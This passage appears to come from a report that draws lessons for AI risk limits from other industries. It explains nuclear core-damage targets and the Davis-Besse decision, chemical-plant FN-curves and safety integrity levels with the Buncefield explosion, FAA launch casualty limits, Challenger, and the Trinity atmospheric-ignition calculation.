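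American manufacturers have voluntarily aimed at the Finnish figure for core damage. In the 1990s the utilities' research institute set a target of 10^-5 per year for future reactors. It called this an "investment protection goal", since a melted core ruins the plant even if nobody outside is hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applauded the target but refused to make it a requirement. This has a practical advantage, because companies have a reason not to announce voluntary targets if they expect the regulator to make them mandatory. But it also left the official limit unchanged while, according to the NRC, risk estimates for new designs fell to a tenth or less of those for operating reactors.

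Congress told the NRC in 2019 to prepare a licensing framework for advanced reactors of any technology, now known as Part 53. A limit on core damage is hard to apply to some of these reactors, such as those whose fuel is already liquid. The version of Part 53 that the NRC published for comment in October 2024 does not include the two working limits or the health objectives as fixed requirements. Applicants would instead propose an overall measure of the plant's risk and a target for it, and the NRC would decide whether to accept them. The 1986 goals remain NRC policy, and in 2020 the Commission told its staff that this policy still provided an acceptable minimum standard for new reactors.

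### How an event tree produces a core damage frequency

Operators can't confirm by observation that a reactor meets a limit of one core damage event in 10,000 years, so they calculate the frequency in a probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst lists events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electricity, and draws an event tree for each. The tree branches on whether each safety function works or fails.

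Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the reactor starts to lose water. Emergency pumps must inject more water, and they fail in 1 case in 500. When their tank runs low, the operators must switch the pumps to the water that has collected on the floor, and this switch fails in 1 case in 200.

| Pumps inject water | Operators switch over | Result | Frequency per year |
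|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Core stays cool | 10^-3 × 0.998 × 0.995 ≈ 9.93 × 10^-4 |
| Yes | No | Core damage | 10^-3 × 0.998 × 0.005 ≈ 5 × 10^-6 |
| No | Not reached | Core damage | 10^-3 × 0.002 = 2 × 10^-6 |

Broken pipes thus cause core damage at a rate of about 7 × 10^-6 per year. If the containment fails early in one such accident in ten, the frequency of large early releases is about 7 × 10^-7 per year. A real assessment adds up many such sequences, including those that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes. Analysts usually get the probability of each branch from a fault tree, which traces a failed function back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

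Each probability has to be conditional on what has already happened. Pumps that fail once in 500 demands on an ordinary day may fail far more often after an earthquake. Using the ordinary figure in that case is the same mistake as assuming that several versions of a program fail independently.

Estimates of core damage frequency are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more, and the NRC compares the mean estimate with its limits. This penalises uncertainty to some extent. If an analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is 10^-5 per year but sees a 10% chance that it is 10^-3, the mean is about 1.1 × 10^-4. The plant misses the target of 10^-4, even though its true frequency is probably ten times lower than that. However, the mean reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the analyst has thought of.

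The NRC excluded sabotage from the safety goals in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. The same exclusion would be a large omission for an AI developer, since many of the harms in question involve deliberate misuse. The advisory committee complained in 1987 that the calculations mostly described a plant's design, not how well its staff ran it. It asked for a separate objective for operation, which nobody had yet worked out. The Commission agreed that good operation was vital but declined to revise its policy statement.

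### The targets compared with actual accidents

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the core damage frequency were exactly 10^-4 per reactor-year, we would expect about two core damage accidents in that time. The actual number depends on how core damage is defined.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage, by reactor: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
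| The same, but Fukushima counts once | 3 | 1.5 × 10^-4 |
| By reactor, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 4 × 10^-4 |
| Severe core damage in the United States only, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 2 × 10^-4 |

Every count gives a rate above the 10^-4 target, but by less than a factor of five. With so few accidents, chance could explain much of the gap. If the true rate were 10^-4 and accidents were independent, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more accidents by now and a 5% chance of five or more. The three reactors at Fukushima failed because of one tsunami, so the 5% figure overstates the evidence that the true rate is above the target. The American figure is even weaker evidence, because at the target rate there would be a 39% chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years.

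Most of these reactors never had to meet the American target, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator had licensed. Operators also changed their plants and training after each accident, so the older years only partly represent current risk. Leaving those years out removes accidents but also operating experience, which makes the result harder to interpret. Including research and military reactors would add accidents such as the one that killed three men at an army reactor in Idaho in 1961.

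The accident record is enough to rule out a past worldwide average far below the target. If the average had been 10^-5 per reactor-year, for instance, even three accidents would have been very unlikely. But the record cannot show that today's plants meet 10^-4. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or nearly seventy years for the 440 or so reactors now in operation.

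Fukushima also showed that a per-reactor limit sets no cap on the chance that reactors fail together, for example when a single flood disables every reactor on a site.

### Running for a limited time with equipment out of service

Reactors, like aircraft, often operate with something broken or under repair. A plant's licence lists its safety equipment and a completion time for each item, within which the operator must restore it or shut down. Shutting down costs money and carries some risk of its own, because the staff have to change the state of the plant and depend on other cooling equipment. Nuclear regulators have gone further than the FAA in calculating how long is acceptable. The basic rule is

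(frequency of core damage with the equipment out − normal frequency) × time ≤ budget

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 5 × 10^-5 per year and rises to 1.5 × 10^-4 while an emergency generator is under repair, an increase of 10^-4 per year. If the budget for added core damage probability is 10^-6, the repair may take a hundredth of a year, or a little under four days.

The NRC and the industry have set thresholds for three kinds of decision.

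| Guidance | What it covers | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | A permanent change to a plant | Increase below 10^-6 per year: generally allowed. From 10^-6 to 10^-5: allowed after further analysis. Above 10^-5: generally refused | The same, with every figure ten times lower |
| Regulatory Guide 1.177 | A longer completion time written into the licence | Added probability below 10^-6 each time | Added probability below 10^-7 each time |
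| Risk-informed completion times (industry guidance NEI 06-09) | A completion time the operator calculates from the plant's actual condition | Added probability up to 10^-5 | Added probability up to 10^-6 |

The first row limits an annual frequency, and the other two limit a probability over one period. This distinction caused serious confusion at Davis-Besse. Under Guide 1.174, if a plant's total core damage frequency already exceeds 10^-4, or its total frequency of large early releases exceeds 10^-5, the operator should propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it the same.

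Risk-informed completion times allow ten times the budget of Guide 1.177, but with more conditions. The operator recalculates the completion time whenever another piece of equipment fails and takes extra precautions once the added probability passes 10^-6. No completion time may exceed 30 days. In the generator example, a budget of 10^-5 would last 36 days, so the cap would apply. The operator may not deliberately enter a condition in which the core damage frequency exceeds 10^-3 per year, however briefly. Without this rule, a plant could run for almost an hour at a frequency of one in ten per year and stay within its budget.

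Ten repairs that each added a risk of 10^-5 would together add 10^-4, the entire annual target, so operators who use the flexible scheme must also track the accumulated risk.

The numerical test is one of five in Guide 1.174. A change must also comply with the regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, and be monitored. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the current edition of the guide, rejects the option of letting operators drop every measure not strictly needed for adequate protection, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

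### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. CBS News reported that 14 plants were due for inspection that autumn. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio. The inspection required a shutdown, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

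There was considerable evidence against waiting. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Even a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September the NRC's staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five tests in Guide 1.174, and the agency drafted an order to shut it down.

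At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the NRC's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to refuel by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", but the staff thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order. After approving the delay, the staff learned that the operator would have other duties as well.

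The decision rested partly on a short risk calculation. The NRC estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water about once in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such a loss would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Together they give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10^-5 per year

The NRC estimated that seven more weeks of operation would add about 5 × 10^-6 to the probability of core damage. Scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 7 × 10^-6, which is close to the NRC's estimate by the standards of such calculations.

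FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002. On 7 March it found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years, and only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The plant did not restart for two years.

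GAO first criticized the estimate for its omissions. The NRC's staff had calculated the risk from cracked nozzles without considering that the leaks might corrode the lid, because they believed the escaping water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, replied that the NRC should have expected corrosion, since French plants had experienced it and published tests described it. The staff also hadn't calculated a margin of error, which the consultants thought would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

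The NRC later included the corrosion when it analysed the event as a precursor, a near-accident that involves some of the steps leading to a real one. It estimated the added probability of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, around a hundred times the 5.4 × 10^-5 that its staff had calculated for a full year. The arithmetic in the original estimate was sound enough, but the event tree omitted the corrosion, and tighter numeric limits would not have exposed that omission.

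People also disagreed about the second factor in the calculation. Ideastream Public Media (2002) quoted an NRC spokesman who said the plant's emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool, although doing so would have been a significant challenge. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists claimed that, by the NRC's own findings, those systems would not work at 82% of American plants. If he was right, 1 in 370 was far too optimistic, but his figure is hard to assess because he gave it in a short broadcast interview.

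GAO's second complaint was that the risk exceeded the NRC's limit. It compared the increase of 5.4 × 10^-5 per year with 10^-5 per year, the level above which the NRC generally refuses a change under Guide 1.174. NRC (2004), replying to GAO, called this plainly wrong because the increase was calculated for a full year of operation, which nobody had proposed. Seven weeks of extra risk raised the year's average core damage frequency by only 5 × 10^-6, which is within the guide's limits.

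The NRC was right that duration matters, but it applied a guide for permanent changes to a temporary condition, and averaging a short period of high risk over a whole year makes the risk look smaller. Guide 1.177 was written for temporary conditions, and by its threshold an added probability of 5 × 10^-6 was several times too high. The later scheme for risk-informed completion times would have allowed it. Davis-Besse's normal core damage frequency was estimated at between 4 × 10^-5 and 6.6 × 10^-5 per year, so by the NRC's estimate the frequency during those weeks was roughly 10^-4 per year. A company that sets itself a limit for AI needs to decide in advance whether the limit applies to the annual average, the probability added over the period, or the rate during it, because otherwise each side in a dispute can choose the measure that suits it.

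The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle the matter. The NRC had kept no minutes of the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy a written assessment. That assessment justified delaying the shutdown partly by saying that all three barriers against a release of radiation were intact and reliable, even though FirstEnergy had found the hole in one of them nine months earlier.

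The seven weeks did little to create the danger. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, and GAO agreed that the damage had built up over years. Over those years, the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer. Its inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogged air filters, but did not recognise what they meant. The plant's licence allowed unexplained leaks of up to one gallon per minute, forty times FirstEnergy's later estimate for the leak that made the hole. For more than ten years, FirstEnergy had also put off modifications that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. The NRC replied that it depends on operators for complete and accurate information, and that FirstEnergy's account of the lid had not matched what investigators later found.

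GAO described the decision to delay as circular, because the NRC wanted firm proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but only a shutdown could provide that proof. The NRC denied that it withheld the order because of a weak legal case. GAO recommended that the agency write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules cover the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers should decide the rest.

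## Chemical plants and the division of a risk target among safeguards

The NRC's health objectives for reactors do not depend on how many people live nearby, but British and Dutch regulators of chemical plants have set some limits that depend on how many people one accident could kill. Engineers can divide a permitted accident frequency among alarms, valves and shutdown systems by multiplying their probabilities of failure. This is valid only if the safeguards exist, work, and fail independently of one another. Several safeguards at the Buncefield oil depot did not meet these conditions in 2005.

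### Limits that depend on the number of deaths

The curves behind HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, which plot the frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N, are known as FN-curves. Such a curve can never rise as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and ask that the curve stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the general form of such a line:

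frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. When the number of deaths is ten times higher, the permitted frequency is ten times lower if α is 1, which TU Delft calls risk-neutral, and a hundred times lower if α is 2, which makes the line risk-averse.

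The Dutch line for a single facility has C = 10^-3 per year and α = 2. It permits accidents with 10 or more deaths at 10^-5 per year and those with 100 or more at 10^-7. HSE's criterion is a single point, 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. The Dutch limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is 4 × 10^-7 per year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's.

Neither country treated its figure as a hard limit. HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded its criterion. HSE says in its guidance on ALARP that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Instead, it asks companies to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expects larger improvements when they replace old equipment. Societal risk still affects what counts as reasonably practicable. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a policy that judgments about gross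 disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

In the Netherlands the line was a guide value that municipalities had some freedom in applying. Authorities had to justify accepting a risk even when the curve stayed below the line. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by Dutch safety specialists from the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation found that FN-curves did not match how officials and residents thought about risk. Planners also tended to use the calculation as a final check, when it was too late to discuss safer designs properly.

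A new planning law, in force since 1 January 2024 according to the regional environmental agency ODRU (2024), therefore introduced "attention areas", which are zones around a hazard where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Officials must still take group risk into account, but they now start from a map of the areas an accident could reach. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, den Breejen (2025) observes that authorities often still look at the level of group risk when they decide whether new buildings need extra protection, and questions whether this makes sense.

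### Aversion to large accidents

The usual argument for a steep line is that a thousand deaths in one explosion do more harm than a thousand separate deaths on the roads. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a neighbourhood, and Dutch officials regarded group risk as a measure of social disruption. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, adds that some companies never recover from such an event. Estimates for the rarest accidents are also the least reliable, so a stricter limit leaves some room for error.

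Dutch flood engineers proposed a formula that leads to the same slope. They wanted to limit deaths across the whole country:

average deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

The standard deviation measures how much the number of deaths varies from year to year, and β is a policy factor that is smaller for risks people have not chosen. A plant with a small probability p of an accident that kills N people contributes about p × N² to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If each plant may contribute only a fixed amount of variance, p has to fall with the square of N, which is a slope of 2. With 1,000 plants and β = 0.03, the formula gives exactly the Dutch line. But elsewhere in the same chapter, TU Delft lists β = 0.01 for factories, which would make the line nine times stricter.

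The main objection is that a victim loses just as much in a large accident as in a small one. The Dutch line allows accidents that kill 10 people to cause an average of 10^-4 deaths per year, but allows only 10^-5 from accidents that kill 100. To meet the stricter limit, a company may spend money on preventing rare disasters when spending it on preventing common accidents would have saved more people.

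A steep line can also reward companies for spreading a hazard across several sites. Suppose the only possible accident at a site would kill 100 people. The Dutch line permits the site an average of 10^-5 deaths per year. If the owner replaces it with ten sites far apart, each with one possible accident that would kill 10 people, the line permits 10^-4 deaths per year at each and 10^-3 in total, a hundred times as many. The slope accounts for a factor of ten, and giving each site its own limit accounts for the other factor of ten.

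How to weigh these arguments depends on what the limit is for. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, judges the rules by a standard consistent with cost-benefit analysis, but acknowledges that the result depends heavily on that choice. The choice matters even more for very large harms. For an accident that kills a billion people, the Dutch line would permit a frequency of 10^-21 per year if extended that far, while a risk-neutral line from the same starting point would permit 10^-12. No AI developer could produce evidence for either number, so anyone setting limits for AI must decide where such a line should stop.

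### Safety integrity levels

An engineer cannot tell from a limit on accidents how reliable a particular shutdown system has to be. The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 addresses this with four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand, gives the range for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
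|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The dividing line is one demand per year, so an emergency shutdown system normally falls under the limit per demand, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls fall under the limit per hour. In the version of the standard that Rausand describes, the limit per demand applies only if demands also come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults.

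Engineers assess a shutdown system that usually sits idle by the probability that it will be broken when needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, a manufacturer's explanation, says that engineers can calculate how low this probability must be from the rate of demands on the system and the tolerable rate of accidents. When a system controls a hazard continuously, a dangerous failure creates the hazard at once, so engineers must limit the failure rate instead.

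For an idle system, testing matters as much as the quality of the parts. A hidden fault that develops at a random time between two tests lasts on average for half the interval, so

probability of failure per demand ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A device that develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours fails on about 0.4% of demands if the company tests it every year, which puts it at level 2. Testing it only every five years raises the failure rate to about 2.2% of demands and drops the device to level 1.

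The standard requires a company to have a minimum level of redundancy, as well as good figures, before it can claim a level. The minimum depends on what share of a device's failures are either harmless or detected automatically. If that share is below 60% in complex equipment, the company cannot claim any level without at least one backup.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Suppose a chemical plant has 20 ways to cause an accident that would kill ten people. The Dutch line limits the frequency of such accidents to 10^-5 per year for the whole site. Dividing that limit equally gives each of the 20 ways a target of 5 × 10^-7 per year.

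In one scenario, the cooling of a vessel fails once in ten years and the pressure rises. An alarm should prompt an operator to act, but this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve should then release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. The plant would therefore have an accident at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-4 per year

This is 200 times the target, so the company adds an automatic shutdown system. The permitted probability of failure is

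(5 × 10^-7) ÷ 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-3

The system may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands, which falls within level 2. The specification needs to include that number as well as the level, because a system that failed almost 1 time in 100 would still be level 2, but the accident rate would be nearly twice the target, at almost 10^-6 per year.

According to Rausand, an engineer may count a safeguard as a layer of protection only if it addresses the particular hazard, is independent of the other layers, works reliably, and can be checked regularly. A safeguard is independent if the company can demonstrate that no common cause could disable both it and another layer the company has counted.

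### How a shared cause breaks the multiplication

Suppose that the alarm and the shutdown system in this plant read the same pressure sensor. The sensor sticks on 4 of every 1,000 demands, and when it does, neither responds. The alarm still fails 1 time in 10 overall and the shutdown system 5 times in 1,000, so testing each one separately would show nothing wrong.

If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of demands. With the shared sensor, they fail together on at least 0.004 of demands, and on about 0.0041 once their other failures are included. The accident rate becomes

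0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0041 ≈ 4 × 10^-6 per year

This is about eight times the target, even though no individual failure probability has changed.

Adding more copies of a device has the same problem. Two shutdown valves that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they were independent. If a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that affects both, such as dirt in the pipe, the pair fails about 1 time in 1,000. A third valve would barely help if the dirt blocked it too. A different kind of device in a different place would reduce the risk more.

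Part 6 of the standard, IEC (2010), includes a method for estimating shared hardware failures. Mistakes in design and maintenance are harder to quantify. For example, a contractor who misunderstands how to install a switch can make the same mistake with every switch on a site.

### Bypassing a safeguard

Plants sometimes have to switch off a safeguard to test or repair it, or because a faulty sensor keeps stopping production. Companies commonly require a written permit that limits how long the safeguard may stay off and specifies what will replace it in the meantime. Someone has to check that the safeguard works again before closing the permit.

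The layer-of-protection calculation gives an idea of how short a bypass should be. Without its shutdown system, the example plant has an accident rate of 10^-4 per year, so in 44 hours it accumulates as much risk as the target allows in a year. If the company posts an extra operator who would stop the process by hand 9 times in 10, the same risk takes about 18 days to accumulate. This holds only if the operator does not depend on the sensor or alarm that the calculation already counts.

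Staff can also bypass a safeguard without switching anything off, by letting the plant run beyond its normal limits. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' 2011 account of the explosion, criticises the depot because its written procedures did not cover when, if ever, staff could deliberately fill a tank past its high-level alarms. The regulators said that if managers wanted to allow this, they should have specified extra safeguards, had staff report each case, and investigated why it happened.

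### Buncefield

Buncefield was a large fuel depot north of London. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck. The tank overflowed at about 5:37, and a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across spread over the site and a neighbouring industrial estate. Someone raised the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump that probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

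The tank had three alarms set at successively higher levels, but all three relied on the same gauge, so none sounded when it stuck. An analyst who assumed that each alarm failed independently 1 time in 10 would have put the chance of losing all three at 1 in 1,000. But the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week.

A separate switch near the top of the tank was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically. Staff tested it by moving a lever, which they then had to padlock in place. The manufacturer had not explained that the padlock was needed, and the installers apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

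The control room screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The company operating the site had submitted a safety report to the regulators, but parts of it described what the company hoped to do. Auditors checked whether safety systems existed but not whether anyone used them.

Each time the gauge stuck was a precursor that the company could have counted. Supervisors often freed the gauge themselves or called in the contractor, but they did not record the faults in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Managers also tolerated long periods without a working switch. Tank 912 operated without one from at least early April to July 2004, and another busy petrol tank did so for at least nine months. At the rates in the example plant, nine months without the shutdown system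 would use up 150 years of permitted risk.

Staff were under pressure to keep the fuel moving. The depot handled four times as much as in the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal had closed in 2002. Supervisors worked twelve-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours in a week, but they opposed hiring another colleague because they would lose overtime pay. When storage space was short, they occasionally filled tanks past the highest of the three alarms. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauges had become unreliable. Shortly before the explosion, the operations manager offered to resign over the pressure.

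Stopping the flow was also difficult. Supervisors controlled only one of the three incoming pipelines. They could not see the flow in the other two, and shortly before the explosion the flow in the one filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour without their knowledge. Staff believed that these two pipelines had priority because the company might have to pay a penalty if it slowed or stopped them. To stop them in an emergency, supervisors had to telephone another terminal, go to a call point on the neighbouring site, or rely on the switch. They had two and a half hours to act between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but no working alarm alerted them. A later version of the gauge software could warn when a reading failed to rise while a tank was filling, but the depot had not upgraded.

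The judge who sentenced the companies said that cost-cutting as such had not been a major part of the prosecution's case, and blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency. The COMAH Competent Authority put more weight on the workload, which it concluded had created a culture where keeping the process running came first. These explanations are compatible, because a complacent company is less likely to notice that its staff are overworked, and overworked staff have less time to chase a recurring fault.

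Even with a better estimate of the accident's frequency, the operators would have underestimated its size, because the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was known at the time. They had assessed a fire in one tank, but more than 20 burned, and the walls meant to contain spilled fuel leaked. Nobody died, partly because the industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. An FN-curve plots only fatal accidents, so it would omit this one, even though The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) put its cost at £894 million.

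HSE's *Buncefield response* says that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, about 1% of that sum. The charges concerned pollution and failures to take necessary or reasonably practicable precautions. None required proof that a company had exceeded a numeric risk limit.

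## Rocket launches, the first atomic test and particle colliders

Launching a rocket, conducting the first atomic test and starting a new particle collider are each single decisions, whereas reactors and chemical plants run for decades and their operators can repair faults along the way. Nobody can reverse a launch once the rocket has left the ground. Before each of these decisions, someone had to judge whether the chance of disaster was small enough, with anything from a few bystanders to all of humanity at stake.

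### Limits for a single launch

The FAA licenses American commercial rocket launches. An operator may launch only if the estimated risks are within the limits in *Safety criteria*, section 450.101 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Who is at risk | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | Expected casualties | 10^-4 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 10^-6 |
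| Staff of neighbouring launch operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Any one of those staff | Probability of becoming a casualty | 10^-5 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 10^-6 |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. The expected number of casualties is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. A launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one casualty has 10^-4 expected casualties, and so does a launch with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a thousand. The probability of any casualty can't exceed the expected number, so the limit keeps that probability at or below 1 in 10,000. But the limit counts one large accident the same as many small ones with the same total casualties, as the risk-neutral lines for chemical plants do.

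The regulations address large accidents with another measure, conditional expected casualties, which is the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 10^-3 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control, the operator must be able to abort the flight or convince the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough. Above 10^-2, an abort system must meet stricter requirements.

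Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of veering towards a town, where it would cause 0.1 casualties on average. This adds 10^-5 to the expected number of casualties, a tenth of the limit, but the 0.1 casualties expected if the rocket does veer is a hundred times the threshold above which the operator normally needs an abort system. That requirement applies however unlikely the failure seems, so overestimating the rocket's reliability is less dangerous. An AI developer could likewise decide which models need a dependable means of shutdown by how much harm they could do, without first estimating how likely they are to misbehave.

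Operators must write their abort rules before the flight, and the abort system must end the flight when valid data show that the rocket has broken one. Operators must also avoid aborts whose falling debris would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue.

An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 3 × 10^-5 expected casualties. Their total, 9 × 10^-5, is close to the present limit for all three hazards combined. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety derived a limit of 10^-4 per mission by comparison with aviation. It wanted launches and reentries to pose a third of the annual risk that conventional aircraft pose to people on the ground, and calculated the limit for each mission from conditions at the time.

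Like any limit per event, this one does not cap the annual total. If every launch were exactly at the limit, 200 launches a year would cause one casualty every 50 years on average, and 2,000 would cause one every five years. A person exposed to a risk of 10^-6 from each of 100 launches a year would face an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000, the same number as HSE's upper limit for an imposed risk of death.

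### Challenger

These limits protect the public but not the crew. NASA's space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), an essay on how people discuss extreme risks, uses the accident as an example of managers disregarding their own experts.

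Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster supplier Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and formally recommended a delay. On a conference call, one NASA official said the recommendation appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

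NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years.

The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011. Two were lost, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about one in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

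Nobody could have settled the disagreement using the shuttle's flight record as of January 1986. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. The record also gave almost no support to the managers' figure. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate it.

Schedule pressure probably explains only part of the thousandfold gap. Price describes the managers' number as a goal, so it may have begun as a target that people later treated as an estimate. The evidence of pressure is much more direct for the night before the launch. By then even the engineers' average was of little use, because the danger depended on the temperature. A limit per launch has to apply to the risk in the conditions on that day.

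Today's rules for commercial launches give a safety official direct access to the mission director, who must make sure all the official's concerns are addressed. The operator must also resolve any anomaly that matters to public safety before the next flight. Both rules would have suited the O-ring problem, although the mission director still makes the final decision.

### Igniting the atmosphere

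In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if a bomb made the air hot enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to Arthur Compton, his superior in the bomb project. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in an interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

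Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known version of the calculation for the Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, so it may differ from what the physicists relied on for the test. They compared how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. Hot electrons give off radiation, and because air is transparent, the radiation escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The fire goes out if the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature.

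"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" made pessimistic assumptions wherever data were lacking, such as that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size would allow and that all the energy released stays where it is produced. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at around a hundred billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

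The ratio of 1.6 is a safety margin, and the paper gives no probability of catastrophe. It concludes that expecting the reaction to spread is unreasonable, but mentions a remote possibility of more complicated burning. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

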